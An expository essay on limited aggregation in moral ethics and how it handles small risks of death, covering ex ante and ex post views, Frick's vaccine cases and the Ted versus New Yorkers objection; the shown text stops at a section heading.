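# Limited aggregation under risk and the relevance of small chances of death

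## What limited aggregation says and why risk is a problem for it

Limited aggregation, which some writers call partial aggregation, is a view in moral philosophy about whom to help when it is impossible to help everyone. Its supporters hold that many smaller harms can together outweigh a greater one, but only if each smaller harm is serious enough on its own to be relevant to the greater one. Philosophers developed the view for cases in which a rescuer knows exactly what will happen to each person. Decisions about health, safety and disasters usually involve chances of harm instead, often very small ones, and supporters disagree about how to count a small chance of death.

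Limited aggregation is appealing because it fits many people's judgments about two choices. In the first, which Lazar calls Life for Headaches in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, a rescuer can either save one person's life or spare each of a multitude a minor, passing headache. Many people think the rescuer should save the life no matter how large the multitude is. In the second, Life for Legs, the rescuer can save either one life or the legs of some number of other people. Many people think the rescuer should save the legs if the group is large enough.

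Full aggregation is the view that it is always legitimate to add up harms to different people and compare the totals. It gives the common answer about legs, but it also implies that some finite number of headaches outweighs a life. Utilitarianism has this implication, and *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve 2015) points out that so do standard theories that give extra weight to the worst off, or on which equality matters as well as well-being, though the number of headaches required is higher. Officials in Oregon faced a similar choice in 1990, when they set priorities for the public insurance programme Medicaid on grounds of cost-effectiveness. They recommended that capping teeth take precedence over treating fatal appendicitis, and the proposal caused public outrage.

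No aggregation is the opposite view, that numbers never count and the rescuer should always meet the strongest single claim. The usual reference for it is John Taurek's 1977 article *Should the Numbers Count?* On this view, the rescuer should save the dying person rather than prevent any number of headaches, but also rather than prevent any number of other lesser harms, including lost legs. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, gives an example that is even harder to accept: it cannot be more important to save a million people from a broken left leg than to save one person from breaking both.

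The combination of answers that limited aggregation gives is popular, at least among people who think about such questions. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. In it, 63.9% thought that enough cases of paraplegia, but no number of headaches, should take priority over a young adult's life. Another 31.2% would have saved the life in both cases, and only 4.1% thought that enough of either harm could outweigh the life. Voorhoeve warns that the sample is probably unrepresentative even of philosophers, since people already interested in the question were more likely to answer.

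### Aggregate Relevant Claims

The best-known version of the view is the one that Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, named Aggregate Relevant Claims. A claim, in this sense, is one person's moral call on the rescuer for protection from a harm. Francis condenses the view to four steps:

1. People have claims against suffering harm, and a claim is as strong as the harm would be great.
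2. Claims compete when the rescuer cannot satisfy them together.
3. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the strongest individual claim competing with it. Otherwise it is irrelevant and drops out.
4. The rescuer should choose the act that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

In Voorhoeve's own statement of the view, a claim is also stronger the worse off its holder would otherwise be. This makes no difference in the examples below, because everyone in them starts from the same level of well-being.

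The third step compares one person's claim with one other person's, and only the fourth adds claims together. A million headaches are therefore never weighed together against the dying person's claim, because each is irrelevant to that claim on its own and is left out of the sum. Since the same harm can be relevant to one competing claim and irrelevant to another, the view can also produce cyclic rankings of options.

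The phrase "strongest competing claim" is still somewhat ambiguous. In *On Limited Aggregation*, Tomlin (2017) imagines a choice between helping two groups. In the first, some people face death and others face a mild impairment. In the second, everyone faces a severe impairment. We could compare the mild impairments with the deaths, which are the gravest harms in the case, or with the severe impairments, which are the harms they compete with. Tomlin argues that both readings cause problems in mixed groups. The two readings are equivalent when everyone within a group faces the same harm.

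### Why some claims drop out

Without an account of relevance, the third step would only restate the verdict about headaches. In *Relevance and Non-Consequentialist Aggregation*, Kelleher (2014) doubted that anything beyond unshakeable intuitions could support it. Voorhoeve thinks something else can, and starts from what people may do on their own behalf.

Suppose a woman will become paraplegic unless she uses her resources to treat herself, and a stranger will die unless she uses them on him. Nobody is to blame for either condition and nobody else can help. It would be admirable of her to save the stranger, but morality permits her to save herself. Paraplegia is therefore relevant to death. If all she faces is a headache, she may not cure it and leave the stranger to die, so a headache is irrelevant to death. The test, then, is whether a person may put avoiding this harm before sparing a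 stranger the greater one. To apply it, the rescuer imagines being each person in turn, with as much concern for oneself as morality allows and as little for strangers as it demands. (Lazar recasts the test as one about duties of rescue.)

The test yields a kind of unanimity in Life for Headaches. Voorhoeve explains in *Why sore throats don't aggregate against a life, but arms do* that the dying person's claim comes first even from the standpoint of each headache sufferer. Steuwer adds in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals* that the headache sufferers would have had no right to put themselves first, so they can hardly complain that a rescuer with no special concern for them did not do so either. Each person facing paraplegia, by contrast, could have permissibly put herself first. The standpoints therefore conflict, and on Voorhoeve's view whom to save then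 depends on the numbers.

Frances Kamm, who defended a related view in the 1990s, emphasises disrespect. As Hart summarises her account in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, it would be disrespectful to a dying person even to consider someone else's lost finger. In Kamm's best-known example, a rescuer can either save one person or save a different person and also cure a third person's sore throat. She judges that the rescuer should flip a coin rather than let the sore throat break the tie. On the explanation in *How to count sore throats* (Bourguignon and Mossé 2025), the coin flip gives the first person a 50% chance of living, and no number of sore throats can outweigh the loss of that chance.

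Kamm and Voorhoeve disagree about how much the personal test can establish. Kamm accepts that each of us has a duty to suffer a sore throat to save a life. Voorhoeve proposed that she should then allow aggregation wherever a loss is too great for anyone to have a duty to suffer it to save a life. Kamm (2015) rejects this proposal in her reply in *Bioethical Prescriptions*. She argues that some losses, such as the loss of several fingers, are more than a person must suffer to save a stranger, but that an impartial allocator should not weigh a loss as the person suffering it does. Elsewhere she has denied that even 10,000 cases of paraplegia can outweigh one death, a position Voorhoeve calls absurd. Kamm has a point about the allocator, who would not suffer the loss. Her verdict on paraplegia, however, gives up much of what made limited aggregation more attractive than no aggregation. Given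 this disagreement, philosophers who accept limited aggregation may still draw the line of relevance in quite different places.

### The separateness of persons

Both accounts rest on an idea that philosophers call the separateness of persons. Someone who sits through an hour of dental treatment to avoid a month of toothache bears the burden and also gets the benefit. When burdens and benefits fall on different people, the benefits don't compensate anyone for the burdens. Nobody suffers the sum of many people's harms, either. If a rescuer saves one person's life instead of preventing a million headaches, each of the million people has only a headache, whereas the one person would otherwise have died.

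Voorhoeve, following Thomas Nagel, takes this to require comparing each person's claim one to one with each competing claim. He also accepts that everyone's well-being has equal value, which is a reason to satisfy more claims rather than fewer. With Aggregate Relevant Claims, he tries to do some justice to both ideas by maximising the satisfaction of claims within a limit set by the one-to-one comparison.

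Some opponents of this argument also appeal to the separateness of persons. *Separate people have independent value* argues that only "aggregationist" views, on which torturing five people to death is five times worse than torturing one, fully respect it. *Each Counts for One* (Muñoz 2024) argues that the premise that each person counts for one does not settle whether more people count for more. The separateness of persons is therefore better read as an explanation of what limited aggregation protects than as a proof that full aggregation is false, and it does not give someone who has no objection to trading a life for headaches a reason to object.

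Steuwer explains why we can't simply keep full aggregation and treat death as infinitely bad. Two deaths would then be no worse than one, and no number of lost legs could outweigh a death, so numbers would not count in cases where they are supposed to.

### A scale for the examples

In one of his examples, Lazar gives saving a life a weight of 1,000,000 and curing a headache a weight of 1. On the same scale, suppose for illustration that the loss of both legs weighs 100,000 and the loss of a finger 5,000. Suppose also that a claim is relevant if it is at least a hundredth as strong as its strongest rival.

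A claim then needs a strength of at least 10,000 to count against one death. The loss of a leg easily meets this threshold. Ten people's legs weigh exactly as much as one life, so the rescuer should save the legs if there are eleven people. The loss of a finger falls below the threshold, so no number of fingers can outweigh the life, although fingers do count against legs, where the threshold is only 1,000. Headaches don't count against death, lost legs or lost fingers. Under full aggregation, by contrast, 1,000,001 headaches would outweigh the death.

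The cut-off is a simplification of Voorhoeve's test, which depends on what a person may permissibly put first. That may not correspond to a fixed ratio, and the ratio may differ between small and large harms. So a verdict that would change if the cut-off were a fiftieth or a two-hundredth deserves little trust.

### The Texans and the New Yorkers

So far, every harm has been certain to happen unless the rescuer prevents it, and Voorhoeve explicitly considers only decisions of that kind. Francis gives a case that this restriction leaves out. One hundred Texans face certain death, and eight million New Yorkers face a one-in-ten-thousand chance that all of them will be killed. The rescuer knows everyone by name and can save the Texans or remove the risk to the New Yorkers, but not both. Francis admits that the case is artificial, but a government faces a similar choice when it must divide a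 budget between life-saving treatment now and preparation for an unlikely pandemic.

One way to compare the groups is by expected deaths, the number of people at risk multiplied by each person's chance of dying. The New Yorkers face 8,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 800 expected deaths, and the Texans face 100. Full aggregation in its simplest form therefore favours the New Yorkers. No aggregation presumably favours the Texans, because each of them has far more to fear than any single New Yorker.

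Limited aggregation does not yet give an answer. Its first step measures a claim by how much its holder would be harmed, but the rescuer does not know whether a given New Yorker would be harmed. Taken literally, the step gives each New Yorker's claim a strength of 1,000,000 if the disaster is coming and zero if it is not, so a rescuer who must decide beforehand cannot use it.

Suppose instead that the rescuer discounts each claim by the chance of death. A New Yorker's claim then weighs 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100 units, but it would need to weigh 10,000 to count against a Texan's claim. All eight million New Yorkers' claims are therefore excluded, and the Texans win with 100 million units against zero. This result does not depend on the exact cut-off, which would have to fall from a hundredth to a ten-thousandth before the New Yorkers' claims counted.

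Now suppose that relevance depends on the harm the New Yorkers might suffer, which is death. Each claim then weighs 1,000,000 in the third step and is plainly relevant. The rescuer must still discount the claims by their probability when adding them, since otherwise a one-in-a-trillion risk to the New Yorkers would weigh as much as certain death. With that discount, their claims come to 800 million units against the Texans' 100 million, so the rescuer should protect New York. The verdict therefore depends on whether a New Yorker's claim counts as 100 or 1,000,000 in the third step, and none of the four steps specifies which.

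Voorhoeve's test of relevance does not solve the problem either, because it gives opposite answers before and after the outcome of a risk is known. Imagine a New Yorker with a one-in-ten-thousand risk of dying in a disaster, who could use her own resources either to remove that risk or to save a Texan from certain death. Before anyone knows whether the disaster will happen, it is plausible that she must save the Texan, since people accept small risks of death for much less. Once the disaster has begun and she will die without the resources, she may keep them for herself.

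An ex ante (before the event) view measures a person's claim by how much the rescuer's act changes that person's prospects while the outcome is still unknown. An ex post (after the event) view measures claims by the harms people would suffer in the possible outcomes. If someone will die unless a coin lands tails, the rescuer can remove the danger, and death counts as a loss of 1,000,000, then the person's ex ante claim weighs half of that, or 500,000. On the ex post view, the claim depends on a loss of 1,000,000 if the coin lands heads and no loss if it lands tails.

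Stating ex post claims carefully requires the idea of a state, which is one complete way things may turn out, independent of what the rescuer chooses. In a simple case, "the coin lands heads" is a state. Francis's example has two states, one where the disaster is coming and one where it is not, and the Texans are in mortal danger in both. Looking at losses state by state does not automatically favour New York, because an ex post theorist still has to decide how to treat a state with a probability of one in ten thousand. Francis reports that the most common ex post views, like the ex ante ones, would save the Texans.

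Supporters of limited aggregation face the problem of risk even if they want to discuss only harms that are certain to occur. Critics have objected that public health systems treat minor ailments, which limited aggregation seems to forbid while people are dying of other things. Voorhoeve replies in part that a cold occasionally turns into a life-threatening lung infection, and that in a large population some people are bound to suffer this and so have relevant claims. His reply relies on the grave harms that these few people will suffer, although each patient with a cold runs only a small risk. Kelleher concluded that the best response to a risk-based objection was to stop appealing to the relative strength of claims altogether, a step he called "somewhat radical".

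The colds also differ from the threat to New York in that each cold takes its own course, so some patients will fall gravely ill and others will not. The threat to New York is a correlated risk, which means it strikes either everyone exposed to it or no one. Suppose 1,000 people each run a 1% risk of death. If the risk is that their office building will collapse on all of them, there is a 99% chance that nobody dies. If it comes from 1,000 unconnected illnesses, that chance is about one in 23,000. The expected number of deaths is 10 in both cases. If a rescuer saves the Texans, there is a 9,999 in 10,000 chance that no New Yorker is harmed and a 1 in 10,000 chance that eight million people die.

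## Discounting each claim by the person's own chance of death

The ex ante view discounts each person's claim by that person's own chance of suffering the harm before testing it for relevance. A rescuer with two options would apply it as follows:

1. List everyone whose prospects differ between the two options.
2. Calculate each person's expected well-being under each option. To do this, multiply how well the person would fare in each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, and add up the results.
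3. Take the difference between the person's two figures. This is the strength of the claim, and it supports whichever option gives the person more.
4. Compare each claim with the strongest claim on the other side, and drop it if it is too weak to be relevant.
5. Add up the remaining claims on each side and choose the option with the larger total.

The second and third steps follow Lazar's definition of an ex ante interest, and the last two come from Aggregate Relevant Claims. Suppose a treatment would cut a patient's risk of death from 30% to 10%. Her claim is 200,000 on the unit scale. If the same resources could save other people's legs, each would have a claim of 100,000, which is easily large enough to be relevant. Two of these claims would equal the patient's, and three would outweigh it.

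One attraction of the view is that it fits common judgments about everyday risks. Francis cites a figure of roughly one fatal injury per ten million car trips in the United States, and some of the dead are pedestrians. Yet nobody thinks it is wrong to drive someone with a broken finger to hospital. On the unit scale, a one-in-ten-million risk of death weighs a tenth as much as a headache, and any one pedestrian's risk is smaller still.

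### Three vaccines

Much of the work on the ex ante view concerns contractualism, a moral theory that T. M. Scanlon developed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Contractualists hold that an act is right if the agent can justify it to each person. They compare the strongest individual objection to each option and choose the option where that objection is weakest, without adding different people's claims together. An ex ante contractualist measures claims as in the first three steps above, but then looks only for the strongest one.

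Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, developed the best-known version. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out the central example, in which a virus will kill one million children unless we produce one of three vaccines:

- The leg vaccine saves every child, but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- The lottery vaccine gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of getting no protection at all. Each child's outcome is independent of the others'.
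- The genotype vaccine fully protects 999,000 children, but is certain to fail 1,000 others. Doctors already know who they are from a peculiarity in their genes.

Frick prefers the lottery vaccine to the leg vaccine, and either of them to the genotype vaccine.

If the paralysis of one leg weighs 50,000 on the unit scale, the leg vaccine gives each child a certain loss of 50,000 units, while the lottery vaccine gives each child an expected loss of 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 units. Every child therefore has a claim of 49,000 to the lottery vaccine, and no child has a claim to the leg vaccine. Rüger gets the same result while treating paralysis as much worse, with life with a paralysed leg worth 8 out of 10. The expected value for each child is then 8 with the leg vaccine and 9.99 with the lottery vaccine. The lottery vaccine has the higher expected value as long as paralysis is more than a thousandth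 as bad as death.

The choice between the lottery and genotype vaccines is closer, because about 1,000 children will die either way. Each of the 1,000 children with the unlucky genes has a claim of 999,000 to the lottery vaccine, which would replace certain death with a 0.1% risk. Each of the other 999,000 has a claim of 1,000 to the genotype vaccine, which would spare them that risk. Under full aggregation, the two sides would tie at 999 million units each. Under limited aggregation, only claims of at least 9,990 count in this case, so the 999,000 smaller claims are ignored and the lottery vaccine is preferred. The ex ante view thus favours spreading a danger over many people rather than concentrating it on a few, even when this saves no lives in expectation.

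Supporters of limited aggregation need not accept all of Frick's ranking. He prefers the leg vaccine to the genotype vaccine because a paralysed leg is nowhere near as bad as an early death. On the unit scale, however, a paralysed leg is relevant to a death. The claims of the 999,000 children who would escape paralysis are together worth almost 50 billion units. The claims of the 1,000 who would die are together worth 950 million, or 950,000 each, since their alternative is life with a paralysed leg. A supporter of limited aggregation would therefore choose the genotype vaccine, for the same reason that she would save a large number of legs instead of a life. This disagreement is not about risk, because both vaccines have certain results for every child.

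### Justifying a risk to each child

Frick's argument for the lottery vaccine starts from a single child, whom Rüger calls Ann. A doctor treating only Ann, and caring only about her interests, would choose a 0.1% risk of death for her over certain paralysis. The odds and outcomes are the same for every other child, so Frick treats the choice for a million children as a million choices like Ann's. Whatever happens afterwards, we can tell each child that we did what was in that child's own best interest when we had to choose. We could not truthfully tell any of them this if we had given them the leg vaccine. The general rule, called the ex ante Pareto principle, is that if one option gives everyone a higher expected well-being than any other option, we should choose it.

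Rüger rejects the argument but admits to finding it "very seductive". Francis finds a similar argument about vaccines persuasive but not decisive, because some children will die, and the vaccine will turn out not to have been in their actual interests. Perhaps people's actual interests matter more than what seemed to be in their interests before the outcome was known. But the same complaint would apply to the doctor who treated only Ann if she died, and hardly anyone thinks the doctor should have paralysed her leg to be safe.

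James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, reaches the ex ante view by a different route, starting from a dilemma for contractualists. If people can object to the harms that actually result from a policy, it is hard to justify the risks that most public policy creates. If they can object only to expected harms, it is unclear how contractualism differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. James takes the ex ante side and tries to show that contractualism still differs from cost-benefit analysis. James suggests that the risk of killing someone on a single trip to the store may be too small for the driver to take into account, although a regulator who sees the pattern over thousands of trips may have to consider it. James also points out that an ex ante contractualist must firmly deny moral luck, the idea that whether it was right to run a risk can depend on how the risk turned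 out.

In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) also counts Stephen John and Rahul Kumar among the defenders of the ex ante view, Kumar for *Risking and Wronging* (2015). John is more cautious than the others in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (2014). The paradox, from the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, is a conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. John argues that ex ante contractualism fits our intuitions in many such cases, but that it may be impossible to square with all of them.

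### One known victim or 800 unknown ones

The main objection to the ex ante view is that it gives far too much priority to identified victims over statistical ones. Identified victims are people who the rescuer knows will suffer the harm. With statistical victims, the rescuer knows only that some people in a group will suffer it.

Francis imagines that a Californian named Ted will die unless we save him. A random lottery will also pick out 800 of eight million New Yorkers, who will die unless we save them instead. Each New Yorker has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being among the 800, the same chance of death as in the Texan case. Each claim is therefore again worth 100 units, well short of the 10,000 needed to count against Ted's, so on the ex ante view we should save Ted. Francis thinks this conclusion is surely false and regards the objection as decisive.

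If a rescuer saves the Texans, very probably no New Yorker will die, whereas if the rescuer saves Ted, 800 people will certainly die. On the ex ante view, the cases are alike because each person's chance of death counts separately, and that chance is the same whether everyone would die together or exactly 800 are sure to die.

The verdict also depends on how many people share the danger, even if the number of deaths stays fixed. If the lottery picked the 800 from only 80,000 New Yorkers, each would have a 1% chance of death and a claim of exactly 10,000 units. These claims would be just large enough to count, and their total of 800 million units would outweigh Ted's one million. If one more person joined the lottery, every New Yorker's claim would fall slightly below the threshold and we would have to save Ted. A lower threshold would only move this switch to a larger lottery. Ex ante contractualists,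 who don't add claims at all, would have to save Ted even if the lottery picked 800 people out of 801.

In a more outlandish version from Francis, Ted stands to lose only his left hand, and the lottery will kill one trillion of Andromeda's quintillion inhabitants. Each inhabitant has a one-in-a-million chance of death, which is a claim of 1 unit. If losing a hand is a claim of 50,000 units, a competing claim needs 500 units to count against it, so we should save the hand and let a trillion people die. The same would be true of a finger, since a competing claim would then need 50 units.

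In Lazar's version of the objection, no one is certain to die. One option leaves Xavier with a 1/2 chance of death, and the other leaves each member of a large group with a 1/10,000,000 chance. Xavier's claim is 500,000 units, and each of the others has a claim of 0.1. Once the group has more than five million members, its expected deaths exceed Xavier's. With ten billion members, the expected deaths are 1,000 in the group and one half for Xavier, yet the ex ante view still favours him. Any reasonable change to the cut-off gives the same result. Returning to Voorhoeve's test of whether a person may put their own claim first does not help either, because Lazar thinks a person could have a duty to run a one-in-ten-million risk to spare someone else a risk of one half.

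A few philosophers accept the verdict about Ted in some form. Steuwer is willing to defend it when nothing yet determines whom the lottery will pick. But most defenders of the ex ante view have looked for a way to justify saving the 800.

### Can well-being tip the balance?

Frick responds by denying that morality consists only of individual claims. He considers a miner, Jones, who will die in a mineshaft unless we pay for an expensive rescue. We could instead spend the money on safety, which would cut the risk of a fatal accident for each of 100 other miners from 3% to 1% and so save two lives in expectation. Frick would rescue Jones. Jones clearly has a stronger claim than any one of the other miners would have alone, and being one of 100 doesn't strengthen a miner's claim. But if 1,000 other miners were at risk, rescuing Jones would lead to 20 more deaths in expectation, and Frick agrees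 that at some such number the ex ante view goes too far.

He therefore distinguishes two kinds of moral reason. Reasons of equity come from the claims of individuals and generally favour identified victims such as Jones and Ted. Reasons of well-being come from how much good an act does, whoever receives it, and can justify saving statistical victims instead. On this pluralist view, we should save the 800 New Yorkers because the gain in well-being outweighs the unfairness to Ted.

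(With 100 other miners, a supporter of limited aggregation does not need this reply. Each miner has a claim of 20,000 units, which is enough to count, and together they outweigh Jones by two million to one million. The New Yorkers' claims, at 100 units each, are much too weak for this.)

Lazar, who credits the point to Joe Horton, answers that pluralism loses what made limited aggregation attractive. If well-being can outweigh equity, some number of headaches will again outweigh a life. In rough figures, saving 800 people instead of Ted gains 799 million units, so the extra weight that equity gives to Ted must be less than 799 million. But then 800 million headaches would outweigh Ted's life plus that extra weight. To avoid this, a pluralist would have to give Ted far more extra weight against headaches than against the New Yorkers. Ex ante claims offer little basis for doing so, since a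 New Yorker's claim is 100 units, a headache sufferer's is 1, and both are negligible beside Ted's 1,000,000.

Frick saw this problem and accepts that reasons of well-being must not simply add everything up. They must let 800 deaths outweigh one, but not let headaches outweigh a death. Francis replies that this returns us to the original problem. A theory of well-being that gave the right answers about Ted and other risky choices, without ever letting headaches outweigh a life, would already be an adequate version of limited aggregation under risk, so there would be no need to add reasons of equity.

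The charge of redundancy is slightly overstated. The lottery and genotype vaccines both lead to 1,000 expected deaths, so a theory based only on expected deaths would rank them equally. Someone who thinks it is worse to leave 1,000 particular children to certain death needs a further reason, and equity could provide one. Francis allows that it may matter somewhat that Ted is doomed while each New Yorker runs only a small risk. But equity would then do little more than settle close cases. Limited aggregation would still lack a rule for small chances of death. That rule would have to come from the theory of well-being, and Frick does not supply one that meets his own condition.

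Rüger adds that opponents of the ex ante view could make the same move. An ex post contractualist would normally choose the leg vaccine over the lottery vaccine, because among a million children someone is practically certain to die from the lottery vaccine. But she could say that a million paralysed legs are so great a loss that well-being should decide the choice. On the unit scale, the paralysis would count for 50 billion and the expected deaths for one billion. If both sides can correct unwelcome verdicts this way, reaching the right answer after the correction is no evidence for either view.

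### When nobody knows who will die

Rüger's other criticisms concern cases where the victims' identities are fixed but unknown. Suppose doctors have tested every child for the unlucky genes and found the 1,000 whom the genotype vaccine will fail, but a computer fault destroys the list before anyone sees the names. As far as anyone can tell, each child now has a 0.1% chance of death with the genotype vaccine, just as with the lottery vaccine. Someone who holds the ex ante view must therefore reject the genotype vaccine if the list survives, but consider it as good as the lottery vaccine if the list is lost. Rüger sees no moral difference between the two cases, since the same 1,000 children will die in both.

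Suppose two genotype vaccines are each certain to fail a different 1,000 children, and the lists of those children are both missing. With no reason to prefer either vaccine, we pick one at random. Before we use it, someone recovers its list. On the ex ante view, we should then switch to the other vaccine, because doing so would reduce the listed children's risk from certain death to a very small chance of death. Rüger objects that this amounts to a second lottery, which arbitrarily favours the children on the recovered list over those whose names are still missing.

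A defender of the ex ante view can accept these results, since many people think that what we ought to do depends on what we can find out. Frick argues that if a test to identify the doomed children would be very expensive, we may use the vaccine without it. We can tell each child that the vaccine was very likely to help, given reasonable limits on what we could spend to learn more. This justification would not cover an official who deleted the list, or who refused to pay for a cheap test so as not to know the names. The defender can therefore deny that the view encourages ignorance, but must still accept the unwelcome result that a computer fault can make the genotype vaccine permissible.

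In one of Rüger's cases, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. One box is made of ordinary glass and the other 25 of heavy glass. We can have him fire into the ordinary box, which will kill the person inside, or into the 25 heavy ones, where the glass will stop the bullets but splinters will permanently disfigure the hostages. Rüger puts life with the disfigurement at 9.5 out of 10. If we refuse to choose, all 26 will die.

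If we can see that a woman named Zeta is in the ordinary box, a contractualist will save her, since nobody else has nearly as much to lose. Suppose instead that the boxes are opaque and neither we nor the hostages know who is where. If the villain fires into the ordinary box, each hostage has a 25/26 chance of escaping unharmed and an expected well-being of about 9.62. If he fires into the other 25, each hostage's expected well-being is about 9.52. The shot that kills someone is therefore in every hostage's ex ante interest, and an ex ante contractualist has to choose it. Rüger finds it very hard to believe that making the boxes opaque could matter so much. He also argues that this is the kind of aggregation contractualists set out to avoid, because the decision depends on how many people are in the heavy boxes, even though adding people makes nobody's injury worse.

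These numbers would not trouble supporters of limited aggregation. The disfigurement is a twentieth as bad as death, so it is relevant, and 25 cases of it would outweigh Zeta's life even if we could see her. But the example does affect them if the harm is smaller. Suppose 300 hostages are in heavy boxes and each would lose only a finger, which weighs 5,000. If we can see Zeta, the fingers are irrelevant and we should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each of the 301 hostages faces either a 1/301 chance of death, which weighs about 3,320, or a 300/301 chance of losing a finger, which weighs about 4,980. Everyone therefore has a claim of about 1,660 to the shot that kills someone, and nobody has a claim against it. So on the ex ante view, 300 fingers can outweigh a life when we don't know whose life it is, even though no number of fingers could if we knew.

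Rüger notes that pluralism does not help here, because total well-being also favours the fatal shot. Steuwer would avoid this result by counting the actual risk to the person in the ordinary box, who is certain to die. A defender who does not want to do this can still accept the verdict, and with better reason than Rüger allows. If we could ask the hostages, all of them would choose the fatal shot. People often make similar choices for themselves. Lazar points out that we take ibuprofen for minor headaches although it can cause intestinal bleeding.

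This defence does not extend to the case of Ted. The hostages all have the same prospects and would all make the same choice, but Ted and the New Yorkers want different things, and saving Ted is not best for any New Yorker. The New Yorkers' small risks are also harder to dismiss than headaches, whose sum nobody suffers. As Rüger argues about the miners, many small risks of death can add up to a harm that a single person suffers in full. If we save Ted, 800 New Yorkers will each lose as much as he would have lost.

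## Judging claims by the deaths that would follow

The ex ante view favours saving Ted because each New Yorker faces only a small risk, even though the rescuer knows in advance that saving him will leave 800 other people dead. Ex post views judge claims by those deaths. Their supporters argue that if someone is sure to die, that person's claim should not be weaker just because nobody yet knows who it will be.

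In *Risking life and limb*, Otsuka (2015) defends this idea with a series of cases that Steuwer retells. A comet carrying a deadly pathogen is heading for the United States, and there are two ways to stop it, each with a side effect. One would release a hazard over Florida that would make a man named Bob Johnson lose his leg. The other would send a dust cloud over California that would kill the one resident, out of forty million, who has a certain genetic predisposition. In a variant called Wheel, the Californians instead stand under a giant roulette wheel whose ball will kill one of them, and nothing yet determines which one. Otsuka thinks Bob should lose his leg in both cases.

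On the ex ante view, each Californian's claim is the weight of a death multiplied by the chance of dying, or 1,000,000 × 1/40,000,000 = 0.025 units. If losing a leg weighs 50,000 units, those claims are irrelevant to Bob's, and we should save his leg and let a Californian die. Otsuka replies that these small risks, unlike headaches, will add up to a whole death for one actual Californian.

Sophia Reibetanz defended a restricted form of the idea in *Contractualism and Aggregation* (1998). She argued that we may count a victim's complaint in full without knowing who the victim will be, but only if we know that the policy will harm someone. Steuwer, like Otsuka, objects that a tiny change in probability can move a case across this line. Suppose a coin flip will decide which of two people suffers a harm. One of them is sure to suffer it unless the coin lands on its edge, in which case neither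 does. Such a remote possibility should not be a reason to discount the complaint.

### Deciding as one would with full information

*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012) offers a more general argument, starting from a real decision. In 2009 a US task force advised against routine mammograms for women in their forties because it judged that, for each woman, the expected harms slightly outweighed the expected benefits. But screening would have helped some of the worst-off women, those with undiagnosed cancer.

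Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve imagine two boys, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger named Teresa treats them both with the same medicine. One medicine would leave each boy with a considerable impairment and a well-being of 0.8, where 1 is full sight. A second medicine would restore one boy to full sight but leave the other boy with a severe impairment and a well-being of 0.65, and each boy is equally likely to be the one fully cured. Each boy's expected well-being is 0.825 with the second medicine, so the ex ante Pareto principle favours it.

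Teresa, however, cares about equality. If she knew which boy would be the unlucky one, whether Bill or Adam, she would choose the safe medicine, because helping the worse-off boy would matter more to her than a slightly larger total. She already knows what she would choose with full information, so Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think it would be irrational to choose anything else. Under their Principle of Full Information, if you know that you would rightly rank two options the same way in every state with a positive probability, you should rank them that way now.

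The argument is also a reply to Frick's claim that we can justify a gamble to each child as the best bet for that child. A boy's guardian accepts the risky medicine only because he doesn't know how it will turn out for the boy. Fully informed guardians would disagree, and Teresa would side with the guardian of the boy who was going to do badly. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve make an exception for people acting as others' agents. If patients have asked a doctor to promote their expected interests, the doctor should not recommend a test that is a bad bet for each of them, even if a stranger or a public official with resources to distribute may reason differently.

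Teresa's reasoning applies to Ted. Whichever 800 New Yorkers the lottery picks, a rescuer who knew their names would save them instead of Ted, and so should save them even without knowing their names.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle does not settle whether to save the Texans. A fully informed rescuer would protect the New Yorkers if the disaster were coming and save the Texans if it were not, so no single choice is best in both states. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve acknowledge this limit and say that their principle implies nothing where only one person's interests are at stake or where everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated.

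Read strictly, the principle applies to even fewer cases. Frick's lottery vaccine leaves each of a million children with an independent 0.1% risk of death, so there is a chance of less than one in 10^434 that they all survive. In that state a fully informed doctor would choose the lottery vaccine, so the principle does not apply even for a contractualist who would choose the leg vaccine in every other state. An ex post theorist who wants to guide real decisions therefore needs a way to weigh states against each other.

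### Three candidate rules

Steuwer (2021), in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, distinguishes three ways of turning the ex post idea into a version of limited aggregation. On the simplest, which he calls actualist, the rescuer should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims, with each claim measured by what actually happens. A rescuer who has to choose before knowing what will happen can't follow this rule, though some philosophers, notably Judith Jarvis Thomson, hold that whether an act is permissible depends on what actually happens.

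The next version might be called the worst-hit rule. It uses the claim of whoever would lose most, even though different people may fill that role in different outcomes. Joe Horton reconstructs and criticises the rule in *Aggregation, Complaints, and Risk* (2017). Steuwer extends it by ranking everyone, as follows:

1. For each possible outcome of an option, rank the people it would harm from the worst hit downwards.
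2. For each place in the ranking, multiply the loss of whoever would fill it by the probability of that outcome, and add up the results. This gives the claim of "the worst-hit person", "the second-worst-hit person" and so on.
3. Drop the claims that are too weak compared with the strongest claim on the other side.
4. Add up the rest, and choose the option that satisfies the larger total.

If we save Ted, 800 New Yorkers will certainly die, so each of the first 800 places has a full claim of 1,000,000 units. Together these claims outweigh Ted's claim by 800 to one. The rule avoids the main objection to the ex ante view without relying on total well-being.

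The ranking matters for this result. Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, defends an ex post rule that compares only the expected strongest complaint against each option. The strongest complaint is a death whether we save Ted or the 800, so Rüger's rule alone would permit either choice. This fits the theories that reject aggregation, for which the rule was designed, but supporters of limited aggregation want the numbers to count here.

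The third version compares the claims people would have in each state. Steuwer turned to it because of what the worst-hit rule implies when everyone faces the same fate.

### One small chance that everyone dies

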